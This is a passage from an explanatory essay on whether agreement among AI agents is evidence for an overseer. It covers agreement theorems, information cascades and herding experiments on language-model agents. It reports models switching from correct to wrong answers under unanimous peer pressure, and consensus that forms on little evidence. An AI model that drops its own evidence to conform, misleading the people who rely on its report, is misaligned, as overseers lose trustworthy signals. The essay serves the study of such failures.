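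Kong and Schoenebeck use a precise version of substitutes, in which the agents' information is independent given the outcome, the same condition that makes it valid to multiply odds. They measure the value of information in bits. Let *W* be the outcome, $X_i$ agent *i*'s private information and *H* the transcript. The *mutual information* $I(X_i;W\mid H)$ is the average amount by which learning $X_i$ would reduce an outsider's uncertainty about *W*. If this is at most ε for each of *n* agents, then

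$$I(X_1,\dots,X_n;W\mid H)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_i;W\mid H)\;\le\; n\varepsilon.$$

The left side is everything the agents know about the outcome that the transcript has not yet revealed. The first inequality depends on conditional independence. If the agents' information is related only through the outcome, anything one agent reveals about the outcome partly duplicates what the others could have added, so their combined information is worth no more than the sum of what each agent's is worth alone. Kong and Schoenebeck show that announcements preserve this independence, so the inequality holds at any point in the conversation. It fails for the two settings, where each agent's information is worth 0 bits alone and their combined information is worth 1 bit.

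If five agents could each add at most 0.01 bits, the typical gap between an agent's estimate and the outsider's would be at most about 6 percentage points when estimates are near 50%. All their private information together amounts to at most 0.05 bits, so learning it would typically move the outsider's estimate by no more than about 13 points. The guarantee weakens as the group grows, because many small contributions can add up.

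Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, independently proved a similar result for two agents under a different condition. At every stage a conversation could reach, each agent's information must have no more value to someone who knows the other agent's information than to someone who doesn't. They measure the value of information by how much it reduces the average squared error of an estimate.

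An adaptation of their counterexample shows why it isn't enough for the agents' information to look like substitutes at the start of the conversation. Two agents estimate the probability that two services have matching settings. Both know which of two installers set up the services. One installer gives them matching settings 90% of the time, and the other gives them different settings 90% of the time. Each agent also sees one service's setting. Learning what one agent knows reduces the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.09, a gain of 0.16. Learning the rest reduces it to zero, a smaller gain of 0.09, so the information looks like substitutes at first. But once the installer is known, neither setting alone reduces the error, while both together reduce it by 0.09. The agents therefore agree on 10% or 90% from the start, even though their combined information would tell them whether the settings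 match.

When the condition does hold at every stage, with *a* and *b* as the two agents' estimates and *μ* as the pooled-information estimate,

$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\big[(a-b)^2\big]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{implies}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu-a)^2\big]\le 10\,\varepsilon^{1/3}.$$

The same holds for *b*. *μ* can be far from the outcome, even though the paper sometimes calls it "the truth". The bound is also too loose to be useful. If the agents typically differ by 1 percentage point, it allows each to be about 54 points from the pooled-information estimate.

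The same paper has a simpler and much stronger result. Under the same condition, agents who tell each other their initial estimates to the nearest percentage point can each get within about 1 point of the pooled-information estimate. The outsider now knows Alice's initial estimate to within a point, so the rest of her private information would improve the outsider's estimate very little. Under the condition, it would improve Bob's estimate even less, because he knows more than the outsider.

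Agreement is also more durable when agents' pieces of information are substitutes. Aaronson notes that, in general, agents can nearly agree for many steps and then "disagree violently". Frongillo and colleagues prove that agents whose information meets their substitutes condition stay close once they are close enough. Their results extend to error measures that treat 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 billion as very different probabilities. This matters to a company judging rare failures, because squared error would treat those probabilities as close.

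It can be hard to tell which kind of information the agents have. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a patient who takes several tests for a disease. One test may tend to give a false positive when another does, while two others may detect different forms of the disease. Someone who sees only the results can't tell how much each one adds to the others.

### Which contracts pool information

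In a market, whether agreement is evidence that the traders are right also depends on what the contract pays for. Michael Ostrovsky's 2012 result, mentioned earlier, applies to contracts that are *separable*. A contract is not separable if, under some prior, every trader would always value it at the same price even though it might be worth something else.

Agents can agree on a wrong price for a contract on whether the two settings differ, since both value it at 50 cents and it is worth either nothing or a dollar. Galanis's contract, which pays only if three facts are all true, avoids this problem. If any fact is false, the agent who sees it values the contract at zero, so the agents can't all be stuck at a price between zero and a dollar.

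Traders may also withhold what they know. Kong and Schoenebeck give a new proof of an earlier result about a market in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Alice does best to reveal her information on her first turn if hers and Bob's are substitutes, and to wait if they are complements.

If Alice and Bob each know one of the two settings and trade through an automated market maker with a liquidity parameter of 100, Alice earns nothing by revealing hers first. If she waits until Bob has revealed his, she can earn $69.31 by moving the price from 50 cents to its correct value. An unchanging price might therefore mean that traders are holding back information that would settle the question if combined.

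### Copies of a model and agents with different files

Two copies of one language model nearly have a common prior, since the same text gives both the same distribution of possible answers. If they have also read the same text, neither has information the other lacks, and their agreement gives the overseer no more evidence than two matching votes would. Copies of one model were in this position in the debates run by Choi and colleagues, where every agent received the same question.

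Agreement can be more informative if each agent has read a different part of the file. But if the agents don't know what the others have read, exchanging probabilities may not lead them to the estimate that their pooled information supports. Suppose the two agents at 80% think it equally likely that they read about the same trial or about two independent ones. After hearing each other's figure, both should move to 85% and stay there. Their pooled information supports 80% if they read about the same trial and 91% if they read about two, and they could find out which by naming the trial. The LessWrong review has a similar example with a biased coin, in which two agents who both say 90% should move to 94%, while their pooled information supports either 90% or 99%.

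Models from different companies are less likely to share a prior. Aaronson questions how much this matters, because something must have caused the priors to differ, and before that the two agents had the same one. On this view, a difference in training is a difference in information. But to use that earlier shared prior, the agents would have to reason about their own training and each other's. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) studies how agents with different priors could construct a common one. The number of rounds in its bound grows with the number of possible states, so agents that know a great deal may need a long conversation. The prior they construct also might not be the true one.

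Full rationality is probably the most demanding premise. The LessWrong reviewer describes hearing that someone's probability is now 70% and having no idea what that implies. The reviewer concludes that people need to share their observations and analysis. Language models can do this too, because agents in a debate exchange reasons as well as verdicts, and an agent can state the setting it sees. Whether agents do so in practice is an empirical question.

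### Experiments with split information

Psychologists have studied the same problem in human groups since 1985, using *hidden-profile* tasks. In these tasks, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option. Each member also knows facts that nobody else has, and all the facts together favour the right option. A 2012 meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that groups spent much more of their discussion on shared facts than on unique ones, and were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

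Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents must choose between three destinations. They all know that West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, and that East Town lies through a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers. They also all know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, so North Hill looks like the worst choice.

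Each agent also knows one private fact. The four facts are that the river's water level is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a massive fire is blocking the truck. The high river and the dam release threaten the bridge only in combination, and the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel only in combination. North Hill is the right answer, but the agents can't find it by exchanging verdicts, because each private fact matters only when combined with another.

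Li and colleagues first gave three tasks to people and to agents running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. They measured the share of correct answers before discussion, after discussion, and when each participant had all the facts from the start.

| | Split facts, before discussion | Split facts, after discussion | All facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

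The GPT-4.1 agents did better than people when they had all the facts, and worse when they had to obtain them from one another. Across the full set of tasks and 15 models, groups with split facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Different prompts and longer discussions did not close the gap, and larger groups did worse. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well it did in a group, though Google's Gemini 2.5 models did better than most.

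The agents could use a private fact once one of them mentioned it. They failed mainly because they didn't consider what others might know but hadn't said, so they settled on the option that the shared facts favoured. Their agreement then came from evidence they all already had.

These figures don't measure how often groups of agents are wrong on ordinary questions. Most of the tasks came from a program that generated 200 candidates and kept 57. It kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when the facts were split among them and they had not yet talked. The experiment tested models from 2025, and nobody told the agents that their information differed. A company that divides a file among its agents can tell them that their information differs, and can require each one to report what only it has read. Li and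 colleagues found that a simple, structured way of communicating substantially improved results across several families of models.

The company can also give everything the agents have read to one fresh agent and compare its answer with the group's, which is much harder to do with a human committee. If the group has agreed on 80% and the fresh agent's estimate is 15%, someone should look for facts that the group never combined. The fresh agent's answer only approximates the pooled-information estimate, since single agents with all the facts still got almost a fifth of the tasks wrong. The check is also less reliable when the combined files are too long for one agent to read carefully, which may be why the company divided them.

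## How an information cascade settles on very little evidence

The agents in Aumann's theorem exchange exact probabilities. Suppose instead that each of the company's agents runs its own test of the software change, and then they take turns posting only "safe" or "unsafe" in a channel where each can read the earlier posts. Even if all of them are perfectly rational, they can stop pooling their information after the second post, however many agents follow.

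### Herds, conformity and cascades

A *herd* has formed when every agent from some point on makes the same choice. Observing a herd isn't enough to tell why it formed. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, list several older explanations, including punishment for dissenters, choices that are more beneficial when others make them too, and a desire to fit in. These are forms of *conformity*, in which agents gain by matching one another. In an *information cascade*, agents want only to be right. An agent is in a cascade if the earlier choices outweigh any private information it could have, so that its best choice is the same regardless of that information.

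Herds and cascades can occur separately. Agents who post their test results along with their verdicts will eventually all give the correct verdict, which is a herd without a cascade. The review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021; published in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, 2024) gives an example of a cascade without a herd. If each option becomes less attractive as more agents choose it, agents can end up alternating between two options regardless of their private information.

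### A hundred diners and one tip

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better, and everyone has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person with the only tip for A chooses first. The second person infers that tip from the first person's choice. It cancels her own, so she goes by the initial 51% and picks A. She would also have picked A if her tip had favoured A, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. The same is true for everyone after that, so all 100 go to A.

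If tips are right 70% of the time, these 100 choices make it only 71% likely that A is the right choice, because they reveal only one tip. All 100 tips together would make B practically certain. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee calls the harm she does to those behind her a "herd externality".

Banerjee's formal model has a continuous range of options, and only one of them pays. Some people have a tip, which is either exactly right or random. If the first two people pick the same option because of a tip, a third person with a different tip should join them. Anyone whose tip matches an earlier choice should follow it, because two random tips would never coincide. The chance that nobody finds the right option stays above a fixed minimum, however large the population is. That chance would shrink to zero as the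 population grew if people couldn't see one another's choices.

### Two verdicts are enough

The 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues has only two options, which makes its probabilities easy to compute. Suppose half of all changes like this one are safe. Whether a change is safe or unsafe, each agent's test gives the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the other tests. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. Suppose this change is safe.

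Agent 1 posts whatever its test showed, so it says "safe" with probability 0.70. Agent 2 can infer agent 1's result. If agent 2's own test agrees, it posts the same verdict. If not, the two results cancel and it tosses a coin. The possible outcomes are:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{both say safe}) &= 0.70\,(0.70+0.30\times 0.5)=0.595,\\
P(\text{both say unsafe}) &= 0.30\,(0.30+0.70\times 0.5)=0.195,\\
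P(\text{they disagree}) &= 0.21.
\end{aligned}$$

If agents 1 and 2 both said "safe", agent 3 knows that the first test passed and that the second probably did. A safe change would produce these two posts with probability 0.595 and an unsafe one with probability 0.195, so the odds that the change is safe are about 3.05 to 1. If agent 3's own test failed, the odds fall to 1.31 to 1, and it still says "safe". It would have said the same after a pass, so it is in a cascade. Agent 4 therefore learns nothing from agent 3's post, and it and every later agent start from the same odds of 3.05 to 1.

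If the first two agents disagree, their posts cancel and agent 3 is in the position agent 1 was in. A cascade can then begin with the next pair. After ten agents, fewer than one sequence in 2,000 still has no cascade. For tests with accuracy *p*, the probability that the eventual cascade is correct is

$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)},$$

which is 0.753 for *p* = 0.7. About 25% of cascades are therefore wrong, whether twenty agents follow or twenty million. An agent that relied on its own test would be right 70% of the time, so reading everyone else's verdicts adds only 5 percentage points. If twenty agents posted their test results instead, the majority of results would be right about 97% of the time.

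The order of the test results can decide the outcome. If the first two tests pass and the next two fail, everyone says "safe", but if the same four results come in the opposite order, everyone says "unsafe". Early choices also mattered in the Music Lab experiments, where different songs became popular in parallel groups of listeners.

### What twenty identical verdicts are worth

An overseer who reads each post as an independent test result multiplies the odds by 7/3 every time.

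| Posts of "safe" in a row | Odds if each post were an independent test | Correct odds | Outsider's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 3.05 to 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 12.7 to 1 | 3.05 to 1 | 75% |
| 20 | 23 million to 1 | 3.05 to 1 | 75% |

A tally of 19 to 1 can reflect just as little evidence. If agent 1 posts "safe", agent 2 posts "unsafe" and all the others post "safe", the first two posts cancel out and the next two start a cascade.

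The verdict has settled by this point, so waiting for more posts won't help. The outsider's estimate of 75% is calibrated, because 75% of the changes that such agents settle on calling "safe" are safe. To compute it, the overseer needs to know the order of the posts, which posts each agent could see and how reliable the tests are, none of which a bare count includes.

Giving one agent better information can make the group less accurate. Suppose agent 1 has a slightly better test than the others, right 71% of the time. Agent 2 then follows agent 1 even if its own test disagrees, and so does everyone else. The final verdict is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. A company that asks its strongest model first could lose accuracy this way. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their review that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted from most junior to most senior,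 and that some US Navy courts still do.

Another remedy, which Banerjee also suggests, is to stop the first few agents from seeing one another's choices. If nine agents post independently, their majority is right 90% of the time, and every agent that then reads all nine posts can do at least as well.

### One public test can break a cascade

Suppose that after twenty posts of "safe", the company publishes a failing result from one more test, also 70% accurate. The odds fall from 3.05 to 1.31, and the outsider's estimate falls from 75% to 57%. Agent 21 now follows its own test, because a pass would raise the odds to 3.05 and a failure would lower them to 0.56. The agents return to a cascade on "safe" in two-thirds of such cases and end in one on "unsafe" in the other third.

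Several of the twenty agents probably had failed tests as well. A failed test that stays private lowers only that agent's confidence in "safe" to 57%, and the agent still says "safe". Making the result public would lower everyone's confidence to 57%, so the next agent's verdict would depend on its own private test.

A cascade can also end without new evidence if the agents suspect that the facts have changed. In this example, agents would go back to relying on their own tests if there were more than a 21% chance that someone had since rewritten the software so thoroughly that it was again as likely to be unsafe as safe.

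This fragility helps distinguish a cascade from conformity. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that punishment, shared payoffs and a preference for conformity produce behaviour that small shocks can't dislodge, and that it becomes more robust the longer it lasts. An overseer could therefore publish the result of a genuine additional test and see whether later agents start to disagree. If they don't, even after several contrary results, something other than a rational cascade is keeping them in agreement.

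### Finer answers and stronger evidence

Cascades depend on agents giving answers that are coarser than their beliefs. If each agent posted its exact probability, the others could work out its test result, and the public evidence would keep growing.

Slightly more detailed answers may not be enough, though. In an example from the review, agents can answer 0, 1/2 or 1, and their loss is the square of the distance from the truth. With a 70% test, agent 1's expected loss is 0.30 if it follows the test and 0.25 if it answers 1/2, so it answers 1/2 whatever the test showed, and so does every later agent. If the only answers were 0 and 1, agent 1 would have revealed its test result. With five evenly spaced answers, an agent whose test passed answers 3/4, which also reveals its result, and the typical error of the final answer falls from 0.5 to below 0.2.

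The outcome also depends on how strong the private evidence can be. A 70% test can never justify more than 70% confidence by itself, so the public odds can grow too large for any one test to reverse. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that agents eventually learn the truth if private evidence is *unbounded*, meaning that it occasionally justifies confidence arbitrarily close to 0% or 100%. If its strength is limited, they can settle on the wrong answer. In some of these cases no agent ever ignores its own evidence completely, but the outsider learns so much less from each post than from the last that its estimate still stops short of certainty.

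For an example of unbounded evidence, suppose each test gives a score *s* between 0 and 1, with density 2*s* if the change is safe and 2 − 2*s* if it is unsafe. From an even start, a score of *s* justifies a probability of exactly *s*. If the public odds are *R* to 1 in favour of "safe", the next agent says "unsafe" only if its score is below 1/(*R* + 1). A post of "safe" therefore changes the odds to

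$$R\times\frac{1-\left(\frac{1}{R+1}\right)^2}{\left(\frac{R}{R+1}\right)^2}=R+2.$$

Each further "safe" adds 2 to the odds, so twenty in a row give odds of 41 to 1. If they were independent verdicts, the odds would be 3.5 billion to 1. A single dissenter at that point would lower the outsider's estimate from 98% to 33%, because only an agent with very strong evidence would dissent.

Learning can still be extremely slow. If the change is unsafe, some agent will eventually say so, but in this example the average number of agents before the first correct verdict is infinite. According to the review, no data could distinguish a case where very strong evidence is possible but very rare from one where the strength of evidence is limited.

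The problem gets worse if collecting evidence uses even a small amount of resources. In the model with 70% tests, agent 2 can do no better by running a test than by copying agent 1, so it won't run one. Neither will any later agent, so the whole group relies on a single test. AI agents with limited computing power for tests would face the same choice.

### Why prices resist cascades

A market gives agents a reason to act on evidence that a verdict would hide. After two posts of "safe", an agent whose test failed puts the probability that the change is safe at 57%. It would still give the verdict "safe", but it would sell a contract on "safe" at 75 cents. An agent whose test passed puts the probability at 88% and would buy. Because their trades differ, the price can continue to reflect new evidence.

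Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, found that price adjustments prevent herding if traders' private information is only about how an event affects an asset's value. Herding returns if it is also uncertain whether the event has happened. Some traders then buy after a price rise even though their own information would have led them to sell at the opening price. This need not distort the price, since the market treats trades during herding as less informative. But if the quality of traders' information is uncertain too, herding can cause substantial short-run mispricing. Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino later found signs in New York Stock Exchange data of this trend-following and of prices that failed to reflect private information.

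Trading costs can bring back a true cascade, in which nobody trades. At a price of 75 cents, an agent with a failed test expects to gain about 18 cents by selling. At 99 cents, it expects to gain only 1.3 cents, so a fee of 2 cents would stop it from trading. The price would then stay at 99 cents no matter how many agents privately saw their tests fail.

### Mistaking imitation for evidence

So far, every agent has understood that later posts may be imitation. In 2010, Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin studied agents who don't understand this. These agents assume that everyone before them acted on private information alone, so after twenty posts of "safe" they put the odds at 23 million to 1. Their cascade isn't fragile, because it would take twenty failed public tests to bring them back to even odds.

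Agents that post exact probabilities can still settle on a wrong answer from very little evidence. If each treats every earlier post as separate evidence, agent 3 counts agent 1's test twice, once from agent 1's post and once as part of agent 2's. Agent 4 counts it four times, and agent 10 counts it 256 times. If the first two tests are wrong and the next eight are right, agent 10 will be virtually certain of the wrong answer.

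Aislinn Bohren's 2016 model covers less extreme mistakes. Some agents see earlier choices and others don't, and everyone estimates the share who do. If the estimate is roughly right, the agents who see earlier choices eventually learn the truth. If it is far too low, they mistake imitation for evidence and become certain of an answer that may be wrong. If it is far too high, they dismiss real evidence as imitation, and their opinions fluctuate forever.

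### Agents who keep gathering evidence

Each agent in a classic cascade chooses once. In *Rational Groupthink* (2014), Harel, Mossel and colleagues study agents who receive a new private signal in every round, choose, and then see everyone else's choices. Each agent would eventually learn the truth from its own signals alone, so a wrong consensus must eventually end, though it can last a long time.

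For a single agent, the probability of a wrong choice after *t* rounds falls roughly as $e^{-rt}$, where *r* depends on the quality of the signals. If *n* agents share all their signals, it falls as $e^{-nrt}$. If they see only one another's choices and their signals are normally distributed, it cannot fall faster than about $e^{-4rt}$, however large *n* is. In the long run, a hundred such agents learn more slowly than four who share their signals, and their choices convey at most 4% of their private information.

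This happens because an early consensus makes dissent hard to justify. An agent needs unusually strong private evidence to break with it, and each round without dissent makes the consensus look a little more credible. If all the agents have been wrong in every round, then as the rounds go on, each agent's private evidence is increasingly likely to strongly favour the correct answer. An overseer could discover this by asking each agent what it would conclude from its own evidence alone.

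A cascade can start in the second round. Harel and colleagues model groups in which each round's signals, taken together, are enough to be right about 84% of the time, whatever the group's size. In a large enough group, everyone almost certainly adopts the first-round majority view in round two and keeps it for any given number of rounds. In very large groups, that majority is right about 79% of the time. If the agents shared their signals, they would be right 98% of the time after four rounds. The model assumes that agents try only to be right in the current round, even when another choice would tell the others more.

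### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced the first laboratory cascades in 1997, in an experiment where people drew balls from an urn and learned from one another's decisions. A run of identical guesses could be a cascade, or it could be a herd in which everyone still uses their private information. To distinguish the two, Çelen and Kariv (2004) asked people for their beliefs as well as their choices in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*.

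People in such experiments usually don't behave like the agents in the theory. A 2010 meta-study by Georg Weizsäcker, cited in *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), found that people follow their own information more often than is good for them. Later work with more data found a smaller effect. When people follow their own information, their choices are more informative to those who choose later. But in a study of professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade, participants followed others' wrong choices against their own signals.

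In a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, people made choices in groups of four, with each group choosing at the same time. All four had seen the same earlier choices, so people who chose later needed to subtract that shared influence, which can mean giving some early choices negative weight. People rarely did this, and on average they would have done much better by ignoring their predecessors.

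Agranov and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the setting in *Rational Groupthink*. Their 606 participants guessed over twenty rounds whether an urn held six red and four green balls or the reverse, and each saw one new ball per round. People who also saw their group's guesses did better than people who saw only their own balls, but worse than people who saw everyone's balls. When people saw others' guesses but not others' balls, groups of eight did no better than groups of four. Agranov and colleagues loosely compare this result to the limit that Harel and colleagues proved, but that limit concerns the long run, so the experiment isn't a close test of it. By round 20, rational agents would still have been more accurate in groups of eight (90%) than in groups of four (86%).

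Some groups of eight saw all the balls and all the guesses. The guesses added no information about the urn, yet these groups were right about 5% more often than groups that saw only the balls. People relied on others' guesses mainly when the numbers of red and green balls were close, which was also when they made the most mistakes. Those guesses reflected other people's counting, so imitation corrected errors of reasoning. It also made the majorities about 10% larger, so agreement rose more than accuracy did.

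## Herding in populations of AI agents

Cascade theory mostly describes ideal agents, so whether language models herd is an experimental question. One test copies Music Lab, an online experiment with human participants published by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts in 2006.

Participants in Music Lab could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Each participant belonged to one of several isolated "worlds". In the independent world, participants saw nothing about other people's choices. In eight other worlds, they saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The first experiment showed the songs in a random grid, and the second, with new worlds, ranked them by downloads. In both, visible download counts made the songs' success more unequal and more variable between worlds, especially when the songs were ranked.

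The measure of a song's *intrinsic appeal* is its share of downloads in the independent world, where participants can't see one another's choices. This share reflects only what they choose on their own, so a popular song with low intrinsic appeal isn't a wrong answer.

### Music Lab with 13 language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with 13 models. They used 48 newly generated songs so that no model could know them from training. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. It chose four of the 48 songs by title, read their lyrics instead of listening to them, and decided which of the four to recommend.

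Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and sixteen influence worlds of 720 agents each. In eight of these, the weak-influence worlds, agents saw how many recommendations each song had, with the titles in random order. In the other eight, the strong-influence worlds, agents also saw the counts, but the titles were sorted by popularity. Agents acted one at a time and did not talk to each other. A high count could help a song twice, first by leading agents to open it and then by leading them to recommend it.

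Hashemi and colleagues measure how far each world *w* departs from independent judgment with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$D_w=\sum_{i} p_w(i)\,\ln\frac{p_w(i)}{p_{\text{ind}}(i)},$$

where $p_w(i)$ is song *i*'s share of recommendations in that world and $p_{\text{ind}}(i)$ its share in the independent world. Suppose there are only two songs, each with half the independent recommendations. A world that ends with an 80–20 split has a divergence of 0.19, whichever song is ahead.

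*Unpredictability* is the average difference in a song's share between two influence worlds, taken over all songs and all 28 pairs of worlds. If the same song gets 80% in all eight worlds, unpredictability is zero, even though every world's result differs from independent judgment. If each of the two songs instead gets 80% in four worlds, divergence is the same but unpredictability is 0.34.

The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, while that of the small model Gemma 3 4B was more than eight times as large.

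Unpredictability averaged 0.0239 across the 13 models under strong influence. With 48 songs, this means about 57% of one world's recommendations would have to move to other songs to match another world's shares, compared with about 7% for two random halves of an independent world. An overseer normally sees only one world, so they would have to restart the same agents from zero several times to learn how differently the process could have gone.

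### Reading the count after 30 agents, and halfway

Hashemi and colleagues correlated each song's share among the first 30 agents in an influence world, about 4% of the total, with its share among all later agents in that world. They also correlated songs' shares in the influence worlds with their intrinsic appeal. The first correlation was higher than the second for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence.

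| | Weak: first 30 agents | Weak: intrinsic appeal | Strong: first 30 agents | Strong: intrinsic appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Average, 5 reasoning models | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Average, 8 other models | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |

Later Gemma 3 4B agents copy the recommendations of earlier ones, so an early count has a small convergence error and predicts the final count very well, but it is a poor guide to what the agents would have chosen independently. People behaved this way only when the list was ordered by popularity.

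Another test shows whether waiting helps. It splits each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half, ranks the songs within each half, and correlates each ranking with the independent one. A higher correlation in the later half means that recent choices have moved towards intrinsic appeal.

Among people, the correlation rose in 15 of 16 worlds, from 0.63 to 0.77 on average under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Someone reading the human count halfway through could therefore expect later choices to correct it somewhat. Among the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Each world stopped after 720 agents, so correction might still come in a longer run.

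The comparison with people is only approximate. People heard music, chose how many songs to try, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. Unlike most of the models, they also favoured songs near the top of a list even when the order was random. List position may therefore have caused part of the human herding under strong influence. If so, the gap between models and people is larger than it looks.

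When agents could open twelve songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, so part of the effect came from how few songs each agent examined. Every population consisted of copies of one model, and a mixed group might behave differently. Following the count is not necessarily a mistake here, because the agents had to decide what to recommend to others, and earlier recommendations are some evidence of what others like.

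### Peers who are right and peers who are wrong

Questions with known answers show whether following others does harm. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026, *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*) tested four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, saw answers from six simulated peers, and answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

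Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, models abandoned a correct answer 62.9% of the time, compared with 15.6% in the baseline. When all six gave the correct answer, models corrected a wrong answer 51.5% of the time, compared with 32.7% in the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons.

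The baseline also exaggerates the asymmetry. The correct answer already had the most votes in the baseline, so six correct peers shifted the balance of answers less than six wrong ones did. The final rates of 62.9% and 51.5% are much closer together than the increases. The model Qwen2.5-7B switched to the unanimous answer more than 95% of the time, whether that answer was right or wrong, so an overseer who sees it change its answer learns what its peers said but almost nothing about whether they were right.

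How readily an agent switches answers depends on its confidence. *Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) measured confidence as the probability that a model assigns to each possible answer. GPT-4o mini switched 48% of the time when a single peer gave the answer that GPT-4o mini had rated second most likely, and 29% of the time when the peer gave the one rated least likely. On factual questions, a peer giving the second-most-likely answer reduced accuracy from 49% to 45%.

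Cho and colleagues also had groups of five agents answer difficult questions and counted a group as correct only if all five gave the right answer. Dividing the share of correct groups by the share of unanimous groups gives the fraction of unanimous answers that were right.

| What the agents did | Unanimous | Unanimous and right | Unanimous answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned step by step, saw no peers | 28% | 23% | about 82% |
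| Saw peers' answers with reasons | 54% | 29% | about 54% |
| Saw peers' answers without reasons | 69% | 16% | about 23% |

The three conditions also differed in other ways. For example, the prompt described the peers who gave reasons as having graduate degrees and the others as having only high-school diplomas. Agents that saw no peers may also have agreed mainly on the easier questions. Still, unanimity was most common where it was least reliable, so a bare count of agreeing agents would have badly misled an overseer.

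### Traders who ignored the crowd

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found almost no herding. Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals, replacing the people with four language models. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each agent sees the current price and earlier trades, and chooses whether it would buy, sell or do nothing after a good signal and after a bad one. Signals are right 70% of the time.

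In the first version, the price fully reflects those trades, so agents should always follow their own signals. The models bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the second version, the price adjusts too slowly, so copying earlier traders is sometimes profitable. The models followed their signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals. The models never herded, although herding was optimal in over a third of their decisions. The paper calls following one's signal "rational" throughout, even where herding would have been more profitable.

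The models' written reasoning explains much of this. In about two-thirds of cases, the models valued the asset using only their own signal, at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. One agent, offered the asset at 15.52, said it would buy even after a bad signal because 30 is more than 15.52. But the low price already reflected other traders' bad signals, and combined with another bad signal it implied a value of about 7.

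With the price fixed at 50, the experiment resembles the classic cascade model, and the AI agents followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions. Doing so costs the agents money, but an overseer who knew they behaved this way could treat twenty identical trades as nearly independent evidence.

This behaviour is easy to change. When Hansen and Lee told the models in the second version each time herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of decisions, still well short of the 82% in which it was optimal.

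The findings may not extend to markets where agents must forecast prices. In the simulated asset market of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models' forecasts strongly extrapolated recent price trends, and the models acted on those forecasts. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that such markets can behave in many different ways and that bubbles are hard to predict. Hansen and Lee cite another experiment in which language models kept prices close to the asset's underlying value.

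The song experiment gave agents only titles and counts when they chose what to read, whereas Hansen and Lee gave their agents a private signal with a stated accuracy. This may explain much of the difference, because an agent that can easily calculate its own answer has less need to rely on other agents' choices.

### Groups that settle against their own leaning

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied agents that had very little information besides the majority opinion. Each of 50 agents supports one of two opinions. At every step, a randomly chosen agent sees a list of the others' opinions and chooses which one to support. It has no memory and doesn't see its own previous opinion.

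Let *m* be the number supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. For nearly all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing A closely followed

$$P(A)=\tfrac12\big[1+\tanh\big(\beta(m+h)\big)\big],$$

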